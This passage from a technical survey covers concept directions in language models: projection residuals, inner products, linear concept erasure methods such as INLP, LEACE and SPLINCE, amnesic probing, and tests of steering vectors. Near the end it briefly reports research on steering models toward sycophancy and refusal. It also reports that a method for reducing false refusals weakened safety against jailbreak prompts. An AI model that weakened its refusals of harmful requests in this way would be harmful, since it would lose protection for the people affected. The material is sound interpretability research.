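cos(z_i, z_j) = (G⁻¹)_ij / √((G⁻¹)_ii (G⁻¹)_jj)

For a table of correlations, the same expression with a minus sign is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after regressing both on all the remaining variables. The sign differs because a partial correlation keeps the overlap between the two variables, while computing each residual direction also removes its overlap with the other concept's original direction.

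With two directions, projecting each out of the other changes their cosine from c to −c. With three or more, the sign may stay the same. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.1, but each has a cosine of 0.6 with C. The cosine between their residuals rises to 0.41, because both residuals contain a negative amount of C. The residual cosines that Ha and colleagues measured for empathy match the formula to within about 0.01.

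If every pair of the k directions has cosine c, the cosine between any two residuals is −c/(1 + (k − 2)c). For c = 0.5, this is −0.5 with two concepts but only −0.04 with 23. Residuals from related concepts can thus be almost orthogonal just because there are many concepts.

### Retained length and rescaling

The inverse matrix also gives the length of each residual. The squared length of d_i is (G⁻¹)_ii, and its dot product with v_i is 1, so the residual itself has length

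‖z_i‖ = 1/√((G⁻¹)_ii)

In regression, the diagonal entries of the inverse correlation matrix are the variance inflation factors (VIFs). A predictor's VIF is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other predictors explain. The VIF measures how much this overlap increases the variance of the predictor's estimated coefficient. For concept directions, R² is the share of a direction's squared length that projection removes, so the residual has 1/√VIF of the direction's original length. In the blood pressure data, the correlation of 0.875 between weight and body surface area gives a VIF of 4.3. If two concept directions had a cosine of 0.875, projecting either one out of the other would leave a residual with 48 percent of the original length.

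The next table shows the effect of scaling a residual back to its original length when both writing directions have length 1. The last column assumes that the researcher knows v_B exactly and that the estimate of v_A contains an error of length 0.3, orthogonal to both true directions.

| Cosine of v_A and v_B | VIF | Length of the residual | Residual rescaled to length 1 | Cosine of estimated and true residual |
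|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 v_A − 0.31 v_B | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 v_A − 0.75 v_B | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.44 | 2.29 v_A − 2.06 v_B | 0.82 |
| 0.987 | 38.7 | 0.16 | 6.22 v_A − 6.14 v_B | 0.47 |

The last row uses the cosine that Hollowell found between "afraid" and "scared." A step of length 1 along this residual adds six units of one concept and removes six of the other. The two changes mostly cancel, leaving a small difference in meaning. More than half of the estimated residual's length is error.

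Before rescaling, the residual contains exactly one unit of v_A, the same as the raw direction, so comparing the two without rescaling shows the effect of the subtraction alone. Rescaling multiplies the amount of v_A in the residual by √VIF, which mixes the effect of the subtraction with the effect of steering more strongly toward A.

On Llama, the cosines that Ha and colleagues published imply that their rescaled interpretation residual is about 1.17 times the interpretation direction, plus 0.50 times the explorations direction and 0.30 times the emotional reactions direction, with each direction scaled to length 1. The last two coefficients are positive because those directions had negative cosines with interpretations. The residual was supposed to isolate interpretations, but it also pushes toward the other two components. It had half the steering effect of the raw vector, even though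 it contains 17 percent more of the interpretation direction.

For measurement, rescaling makes no difference beyond the choice of threshold, since it multiplies signal and noise alike. But the residual gives a weaker signal than the raw direction at the same length, so it is not always the better reading. Suppose B varies independently of A with variance τ², and each coordinate of the activation also has independent noise with variance σ². The two readings compare as follows:

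| Reading along | Change per unit of A | Variance from B and noise |
|---|---|---|
| v_A | 1 | σ² + c²τ² |
| A's residual, length 1 | √(1 − c²) | σ² |

The residual detects A better than A's original direction does if τ²/σ², the ratio of B's variance to the noise variance, is greater than the variance inflation factor (VIF), 1/(1 − c²). At a cosine c of 0.6, B's variance has to be more than about 1.6 times the noise variance, and at 0.987, more than about 39 times.

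The best linear reading is a compromise between the two, with weights proportional to

v_A − [τ²/(σ² + τ²)] c v_B

It subtracts half the overlap if B varies as much as the noise, and nearly all of it if B varies much more. A probe trained on enough data will subtract about the same amount without any projection.

### What "orthogonal" depends on

All of these calculations use the ordinary dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product. Other inner products have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Changing M changes which vectors are orthogonal and therefore what projection removes:

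z = v − (vᵀMb / bᵀMb) b

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proved that training does not determine M at the output layer. A language model makes predictions from the dot products of its final activation λ with an output vector γ for each vocabulary item. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the final activations by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosines between output directions. For example, it can turn (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, into (1, 0) and (0.75, 1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

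*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies this argument to probes and steering vectors. If a change of coordinates multiplies the activations by M, a steering vector v becomes Mv, while a probe w has to become (Mᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. This preserves the dot product of a probe and a steering vector, but generally not that of two steering vectors or two probes. So if a probe does not respond to B's writing direction, that remains true in any coordinates, but whether A's and B's writing directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product.

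Yao and colleagues criticize studies that compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity, or add probe weights to activations, without stating the inner product they assume. The problem is especially clear for the query and key vectors inside attention heads, whose coordinates can be changed in many ways without changing the network's function. Those changes do not affect the main activations passed from layer to layer, where researchers usually compute concept directions. Euclidean cosines there at least describe the particular trained network, but Yao and colleagues want to see them recur across training runs before anyone generalizes from them.

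### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product using the meanings of words. They call two concepts "causally separable" if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can in "king," "queen," "roi" and "reine." A causal inner product makes the output directions of all such concepts orthogonal. Their version is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, counting each vocabulary item once. It rests on the assumption that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen vocabulary item reveals little about a separable concept. Other formulas would satisfy the definition too, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them.

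Suppose the vocabulary has only the four royal words. Being female adds g = (1, 0) to a word's output vector, and being French adds l = (0.6, 0.8):

| Word | Output vector | Share of vocabulary | Share of words in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 25% | 40% |
| queen | (1, 0) | 25% | 10% |
| roi | (0.6, 0.8) | 25% | 10% |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) | 25% | 40% |

The cosine between g and l then depends on the inner product:

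| Inner product | Cosine of g and l | Gender direction after projecting out language |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.6 | g − 0.6l |
| Causal, from the vocabulary | 0 | g |
| Inverse covariance, weighted by frequency in the text | −0.6 | g + 0.6l |

The same operation can subtract language from the direction, leave the direction unchanged, or add language to it. The added language comes entirely from the text, where most of the French words are female. An inner product based on the covariance of activations has the same weakness, because it depends on which concepts happened to occur together in the researcher's data.

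The output vectors are reading directions, so the roles of the raw direction and the residual are reversed here. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of λ with g. Adding g to λ raises these log-odds by 1 but also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 0.6. Park and colleagues prove that a vector that changes only gender must have a dot product of zero with the output direction of every separable concept. They obtain this vector by multiplying g by Cov(γ)⁻¹. In the four-word example, the result is (4, −3), which is five times the unit-length Euclidean residual of g.

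They tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb tense, gender, capitalization and pairs of languages. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king." With the prompt "Long live the," adding the vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

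The Euclidean inner product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, though under it the direction from common to rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, Euclidean cosines did not reflect meaning, while the causal ones still did. Jiang and colleagues offer a reason Euclidean geometry often works even though the training objective does not require it. In their theoretical model, gradient descent tends to place independent concepts in nearly orthogonal directions.

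However, near-orthogonality under the causal inner product is weak evidence that the network uses two concepts separately. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same covariance adjustment to words for joy and sadness and finds them nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Arbitrary categories, such as one containing "toaster," "penguin" and "jelly," are also nearly orthogonal, as are categories built from untrained, random output vectors. The adjustment spreads the vocabulary's vectors as evenly as possible, and in thousands of dimensions this leaves most pairs of concepts almost orthogonal. Projecting under this inner product will therefore often remove very little, whether or not the network uses the concepts separately. The objection does not apply to the steering results, which measure changes in the model's predictions.

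### Languages as overlapping concepts

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed a direction for each of the 28 language pairs by averaging the differences between the output vectors of translated words. In Qwen, most pairs of directions that shared no language were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with capitalization, probably because German capitalizes all nouns.

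Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance adjustment can make directions nearly orthogonal by itself, so they give more weight to the pairs that are not orthogonal. A test on Wikipedia text supports this interpretation. The direction from Italian to Portuguese partly distinguished French from Spanish passages, while the gender direction did not. They also found that the languages in a family formed the corners of a simplex, such as a tetrahedron for four languages. This result is less informative because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same shapes for random categories.

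Some of the overlap follows from how the directions were defined. Even if three languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the English-to-French and French-to-German directions would have a cosine of −0.5, because the French vector is added in one and subtracted in the other. The English-to-French direction is also the sum of the English-to-German and German-to-French directions, apart from differences in the word lists. Projecting the other 27 directions out of it would leave mostly the effects of those differences. A more sensible confounder set would contain only contrasts among the other six languages.

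Marinov and colleagues found that steering the models moved the log-odds of the target words in the expected direction but gave little control over the generated text. A vector can thus be correct for single-word predictions and still have a limited effect on longer outputs.

### Choosing between the raw and residual directions

For two concepts that the researcher wants to keep apart, the choice depends on how the researcher obtained the directions:

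| Type of direction | To monitor A | To steer A and leave B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing directions, such as differences in means on balanced data | Residual | Raw |
| Reading directions, such as probe weights or differences between output vectors | Raw | Residual |

Tak and colleagues steered with residuals of probe weights, as in the second row of the table. But the network's later layers may not decode an appraisal the same way a researcher's probe does. Ha and colleagues started from differences in means, so according to the table, their raw vectors would be the better choice for steering.

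The rule assumes that the directions are accurate. Khan and colleagues computed their raw emotion directions as differences in means, but the main component of neutral text probably contaminated them, so they were not yet writing directions. For monitoring, the confounder set also has to include the concepts that vary most in the monitored texts, and those concepts have to vary enough to make up for the residual's weaker signal.

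Steering also requires that the concepts not affect each other later in the computation or in the output. Ha and colleagues found that the directions for explorations and emotional reactions in Llama had a cosine of only 0.08, but steering toward explorations lowered the emotional-reaction score by 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 2. They suggest that questions replaced sympathetic remarks in the replies, which no projection at the steering layer would prevent.

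In Moshi, steering with Kuli's raw angry direction, the choice that follows from the table, made the speech sound happier, either because the direction was contaminated or because later layers responded to what anger and happiness share. A researcher who does not know how later layers respond to B can steer separately with the raw direction and with the residual before rescaling, then compare the outputs. If the directions are accurate, both add the same amount of A, so any difference in the output comes from the B that the residual subtracts.

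## Erasing a concept from the activations

To find out whether a network needs a concept that it already computes, researchers erase the concept from every activation at a layer and measure what the network can no longer do. If the concept is correlated with others, erasing it also removes part of them, and even the best erasure method cannot avoid some of this loss.

### What linear erasure guarantees

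The usual goal of concept erasure is to change activations so that no linear probe can recover the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. The concept then has zero covariance with each coordinate of the activation.

A linear probe's average output over a group of examples equals its output on the group's mean activation, so if all the groups have the same mean, the probe's average output is the same for all of them. Its outputs may still vary within each group, but under a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, that variation cannot lower the expected loss. The best linear probe therefore gives the same output for every activation.

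This guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser. New data may still contain traces of the concept, and a nonlinear probe may recover the concept from both the fitting data and new data.

### From INLP to LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the concept and projects the probe's weight vector out of all the activations. It then repeats both steps on the projected activations until a new probe does no better than guessing. Each new probe is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so removing them in sequence gives the same result as removing them jointly.

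Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for words with strong gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent.

INLP needs many rounds because each round removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which can differ from the direction in which the network encodes it. In the earlier brain-imaging example, the activation was (s + h, h), where s is the signal and h the heartbeat, and the best probe for s had weights (1, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves half of the signal in each channel, now mixed with the heartbeat, and a second round removes all that remains of both.

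| Method | Activation afterward |
|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (h + s/2, h + s/2) |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, h) |
| LEACE | (h, h) |

Mean projection instead removes the difference in means, which takes only one step for a yes-or-no concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less. But in the example, it also deletes the heartbeat from the first channel.

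LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change that equalizes the means. Its formula is

x ← x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ. It "whitens" the activations, which means that it gives them a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. Q projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.

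For a yes-or-no concept with difference in means d, the formula reduces to

x ← x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

In Haufe and colleagues' terms for brain imaging, w is a filter and d is a pattern. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount of the pattern. In the example, it removes the signal and leaves the heartbeat in both channels.

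Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change under every inner product, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection gives the same result in special cases, such as when the activations are white and have a mean of zero.

They also erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158.

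LEACE has replaced INLP as the standard method of linear erasure, although many researchers still use INLP. Work on nonlinear erasure often builds on LEACE. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a nonlinear probe and repeatedly moves each activation in the direction that changes the probe's prediction most. It restricts each move to directions in which nearby natural activations also vary, so that the edit does less damage to other concepts. Its best version first applies LEACE, then removes a difference in how the two groups vary, and then makes these moves. Across 119 text and image settings, this version gave the best results of the nonlinear methods compared.

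### A loss that comes from the labels

Suppose labels A and B are each 1 or −1 equally often and have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier table of 100 examples. The network stores only these labels, each in its own coordinate, so its activation is x = (A, B). A researcher wants to erase A and keep B.

Any linear readout of the activation has the form uA + wB. Its covariance with A is u + 0.6w, which is zero only if u = −0.6w. The only readouts that can survive complete linear erasure are therefore multiples of

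r = B − 0.6A

The squared correlation between r and B is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Before erasure, a linear regression on the activation could explain 100 percent of the variance in B, and afterward it can explain at most 64 percent. If the original correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the limit would be 91 percent, and at 0.9 it would be 19 percent.

The directions of A and B are orthogonal here, so the loss comes entirely from the correlation between the labels. The same limit applies to activations that contain other information, and even to nonlinear erasers, because B equals 0.6A + r and a score with no covariance with A can correlate with B only through r. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the general point that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible if what the researcher wants to keep also reveals the concept.

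The 64 percent is a share of variance, so it doesn't measure how accurately B can be classified. The four combinations of labels give r the values 0.4, 1.6, −1.6 and −0.4, and r is positive exactly when B is 1, so its sign still classifies B perfectly. Guessing that A equals B would then be right 80 percent of the time, even though a linear probe trained to predict A would learn nothing. A nonlinear probe could recover A exactly, because each combination gives a different value of r.

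Overlapping directions cause a different kind of loss, which an eraser can partly avoid. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that when two concepts have directions with a cosine of ρ, a linear map can delete one and leave the other unchanged, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Rescaling a residual direction magnifies its errors by the same factor. No linear map can separate directions that are exact opposites. In 30 small networks of this kind, erasing one feature with LEACE raised the average squared error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.044.

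### SPLINCE and refitting the last layer

SPLINCE, also spelled SPLICE, adds a second condition to erasure. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the matrix P that makes the smallest change to the activations while satisfying

P Cov(x, A) = 0 and P Cov(x, B) = Cov(x, B)

The first condition erases A, and the second preserves the covariance with the task label B. For activations with a mean of zero, the solution is

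P = W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

W is the whitening matrix from LEACE. After whitening, the columns of U span everything orthogonal to A's covariance, and the columns of V span B's covariance and everything orthogonal to both covariances. The method fails if the two covariances point in the same direction, because no matrix can both delete a vector and preserve it.

In the worked example, every method except INLP leaves some multiple of r in the two coordinates. INLP's first round removes the first coordinate and leaves B intact. But B still predicts A, so the second round removes B too.

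| Method | Activation afterward | Share of B's variance that is linearly readable | Average difference in the second coordinate between B = 1 and B = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (A, B) | 100% | 2 |
| INLP | (0, 0) | 0% | 0 |
| Mean projection | (−0.44r, 0.74r) | 64% | 0.94 |
| LEACE | (0, r) | 64% | 1.28 |
| SPLINCE | (0.94r, 1.56r) | 64% | 2 |

SPLINCE restores the average difference in the second coordinate, which can matter if the later layer that receives it is left unchanged. But it does this by amplifying r, including the part that depends on A, so it recovers none of the lost information. As an estimate of B, the second coordinate has an average squared error of 0.56 after SPLINCE, compared with 0.36 after LEACE.

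Holsteg and colleagues prove that methods that delete exactly the same directions lead to identical predictions if the researcher retrains a linear last layer without regularization (a penalty on large weights). These methods include LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection for a yes-or-no concept. The predictions are identical because an invertible linear map converts the output of one method into that of another, and the retrained layer can compensate for that map. The proof assumes that the training loss has a single best solution.

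Regularization breaks this equivalence because it penalizes large weights, so the scale of the remaining signal matters. Holsteg and colleagues retrained the last layer with regularization in tests on biographies and toxic comments. SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than the other methods as the correlation between concept and task grew.

The predictions also differ if the last layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. Holsteg and colleagues tested this with prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that." They tried to erase gender stereotypes and keep factual gender information, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress." In Llama 2 7B before erasure, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. After either LEACE or SPLINCE, the factor was about 0.8.

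The corresponding factor for factual gender was 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE thus increased the model's reliance on factual gender instead of only preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

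Another approach is to separate the concepts before erasing one. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure interference as the share of one concept's readability that disappears when LEACE erases another. In the worked example, this would be 36 percent. They trained a transformation to reduce interference and then applied existing erasure methods. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, while about the same amount of the erased concept remained readable. The gain does not contradict the 64 percent limit, which applies to explained variance after complete erasure.

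### Erasing within groups

In the worked example, anyone who knows B can read A directly from r after LEACE. When B = 1, r is 0.4 if A = 1 and 1.6 if A = −1. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable among nurses. In some experiments, they trained each INLP probe on a single profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for two correlated yes-or-no labels. An eraser that leaves a linear signal for the task in the activations cannot hide the concept from linear probes both in the whole dataset and within each task group. SPLINCE preserves the task signal by design, so it must leave the concept readable within at least one group.

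Their alternative, TC-LEACE, uses the LEACE formula but removes the covariance with the concept separately among examples that have the task label and those that don't. In the worked example, it leaves (0.6B, B), so all of B remains, and A is predictable only because B predicts it.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The lung was collapsed in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. Before erasure, a linear probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.907. This fell to 0.731 after LEACE but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE.

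LEACE damaged the task more than TC-LEACE did, but the two methods hid the tube about equally well within diagnostic groups. The AUROC for detecting the tube with linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.870 before erasure to 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE.

On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE reduced the damage mainly for strongly correlated attributes, and the overall reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of each combination of labels. In the X-ray study, only about 100 images per fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

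### Why probes borrow correlated features

INLP's first probe used only A in the worked example, but in practice even the first probe may use the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if the concept's own features classify every example correctly.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation depends only on the concept and the second only on the task. The examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate and one that weights both equally each classify all four examples correctly. The closest examples are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's decision boundary and 1.41 from the second's. Training that maximizes this distance, called the margin, produces the second probe. Logistic regression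 on separable data tends toward the same solution if training continues long enough.

The task feature helps because it agrees with the concept on the examples closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of correlation is enough for a maximum-margin probe to use the task feature, even though the feature adds nothing to accuracy.

INLP then projects out a direction that combines both features. An activation (p, m), where p is the concept feature and m the task feature, becomes

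((p − m)/2, (m − p)/2)

A task classifier that used only the second coordinate now depends on the concept. The point (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), so the classifier also loses the task information for that example. Further rounds can only remove more, and enough of them remove everything.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in trained models by building task classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each classifier only on examples that shared one value of the concept, then kept it fixed while they applied INLP to its activations. A correct eraser should barely affect such a classifier. They varied how often the task label and the concept agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50 percent (no correlation) upward.

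| Task | Concept to erase | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a number word? (synthetic) | Length | 50% at every level of agreement |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Random guessing at every level above 50% agreement |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% at every level above 50% agreement |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% at every level above 50% agreement |

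Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, with labels that agreed 80 percent of the time, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it had not used before.

LEACE does not train a probe, so the argument about margins does not apply to it, but it can fail the same test. In the worked example, a classifier that uses only the second coordinate receives B before erasure and B − 0.6A afterward, so LEACE has made the classifier's input depend on A.

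### Correct removal can leave information behind

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an eraser failed because the concept is still predictable. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language with only two verbs, "go," which occurs only as the singular "goes" and makes up 70 percent of uses, and "walk," which occurs only in the plural and makes up the rest. The model stores grammatical number on a vertical axis and the choice of verb on a horizontal one.

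Removing the vertical axis is the correct way to erase number. The horizontal axis still encodes the verb, though, and the verb reveals the number, so the activations retain all 0.88 bits of information about number (the entropy of a 70/30 split). Reducing that to zero would require deleting the verb as well. In the earlier example with A and B, INLP's first round was also correct, but it went on to delete B because its rule was to continue until A was unpredictable.

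Guerner and colleagues propose a counterfactual criterion. They split each activation into a concept part and a remainder, then combine each remainder with concept parts drawn at random from other activations. The model predicts the next word from these combinations. The erasure is complete if the remainder carries no information about the concept value of the predicted word. In the two-verb language, the model would predict the singular 70 percent of the time for either verb, so the remaining information would be zero.

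They add three criteria. The concept part alone should determine the concept, it should contain little other information about the next word, and the remainder should keep that other information.

By the counterfactual measure, LEACE removed 78 percent of the information about verb number in GPT-2 Large and 76 percent in Llama 2. The concept part alone carried only 52 and 55 percent of the original information. The remainder kept almost all the other information about the next word. Across all the concepts and models Guerner and colleagues studied, including opinions in restaurant reviews, LEACE removed 64 percent on average and the concept part carried 50 percent. They could not determine whether LEACE fell short because of correlated features or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

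The random combinations used in the criterion include activations that the model would never produce, and the model's predictions from these activations may not reflect how it normally uses the two parts. The counterfactual measure therefore corrects for correlation only to the extent that the model handles unfamiliar combinations sensibly.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing uses erasure to test whether a network relies on a concept. Elazar and colleagues introduced it in 2021, using INLP. The researcher first checks that a probe can read the concept, then erases the concept and measures the network's performance. A drop is evidence that the network used the concept if erasing the same number of random directions lowers performance less. Finally, the researcher adds the correct labels back to see whether performance recovers.

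Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the procedure on BERT, an early language model from Google. They erased three grammatical properties: syntactic relations between words, detailed parts of speech and broad parts of speech. Without erasure, BERT identified 94.1 percent of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in its input. The table shows accuracy after erasure, with the result for random directions in parentheses.

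| Method | Syntactic relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP used 779 projections for syntactic relations, compared with 41 for the other two methods, and nearly destroyed the model. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the test could not show that the loss of grammatical information caused the damage. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the grammatical property clearly harmed the model, while removing random directions had little effect.

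The effect sizes still depend on the erasure method. Erasing syntactic relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points with mean projection but only 7.3 with LEACE, although both methods reduced a probe's accuracy on those relations to 14.3 percent. The two drops can't both measure how much BERT relies on syntactic relations.

The layer where erasing a concept has the largest effect can also depend on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech, the effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17.

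Later layers may also rebuild an erased concept from what is left. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each eraser to the activations that the earlier erasures had produced. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues note that using only that eraser would have led them to overestimate the importance of parts of speech.

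Gentler erasure does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the worked example, erasing A would also remove 36 percent of B's linearly readable variance. The performance of a network that uses only B could therefore fall, wrongly suggesting that it uses A. The random control would not reveal this mistake, because random directions rarely covary with what the network uses. Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of false positive with INLP in classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that imperfect erasure undermines causal claims from amnesic probing.

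The same ambiguity affects the BERT results. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 percentage points with both mean projection and LEACE, while accuracy on verbs did not change. There are few determiners, so knowing that a word is one greatly narrows down which word it could be. Erasing the part of speech may therefore have removed much of BERT's information about the word itself.

Adding the correct labels back raised accuracy to about 97 percent with mean projection and LEACE, above the original 94.1 percent. The labels, or the training needed to use them, must have supplied something that BERT did not originally use. This could also compensate for the accidental loss of a correlated concept, so the higher accuracy does not show that the methods erased only the target concept.

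A more informative control would apply the same eraser to a comparable network that does not use the concept, such as the classifiers of Kumar and colleagues. If that network's performance falls just as much, the drop in the original network is not evidence that it used the concept.

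## Testing what the projection removed

Projection splits a concept direction v into a residual z and a removed component p, and a researcher can steer with either one. Steering with p alone shows how much of the original effect the projection removed and whether p also changes other behaviors.

### Comparing four kinds of direction

A full test steers with the raw direction, the residual, the removed component and a set of random directions. Because v = z + p, the effects on an output score should roughly add up for small pushes:

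effect of v ≈ effect of z + effect of p

This check works only if z and p keep their natural lengths. If their effects add up to much more or less than the raw effect, the response is not linear at that strength, and it makes little sense to say that p holds a certain percentage of the effect. Afterward, the researcher can scale all the vectors to one length and compare them with random directions of that length.

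Suppose A is the target concept and B is the concept whose direction the researcher projected out. The main patterns are:

| Residual | Removed component | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes A as much as v does | Changes only B | The projection removed contamination |
| Changes A as much as v does | Changes neither | The overlap does not matter for these outputs |
| Changes A less than v does | Changes both | p holds shared content, or contamination that also affects A's score |
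| Changes A more than v does | Changes A in the opposite direction | The overlap was hiding part of A's effect |
| Changes A no more than random directions do | Changes A | v worked through p |
| Hardly changes A | Hardly changes A | v works only when both parts are present |

If the removed component changes both A and B, the researcher cannot tell from steering alone whether it is shared content or contamination, and should repeat the test with directions computed from balanced examples.

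The researcher has to measure the effect on B directly, because orthogonality predicts it poorly. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models toward seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal, and measured how steering toward each one changed the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the off-target effect. When Raj compared only their magnitudes, the correlation was 0.04.

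The off-target tests should also include abilities that were not used to choose the vector or its strength. Raj chose strengths that kept accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. On a mathematics benchmark outside that set, accuracy still fell by an average of 10 percentage points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five steering methods, found that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and behavior, so a clean result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

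Off-target behavior that looks normal on one kind of input can change on another. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested a method for making models refuse fewer harmless requests. It projects the direction for justified refusal out of the direction for false refusal, then erases the result from the activations. Across four models, the safety score on ordinary harmful requests changed by −3 to +5 percentage points. The score fell by 9 to 25 points when the same requests came with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying. The projection preserved justified refusal only on requests like those used to compute its direction.

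The comparison should cover several strengths, fresh samples of the extraction examples, and more than one confounder set. At a single strength, one vector's effect may have leveled off while another's is still rising. If the residual loses half its effect with one confounder set and none with another, the researcher should report both results.

### Random directions as controls

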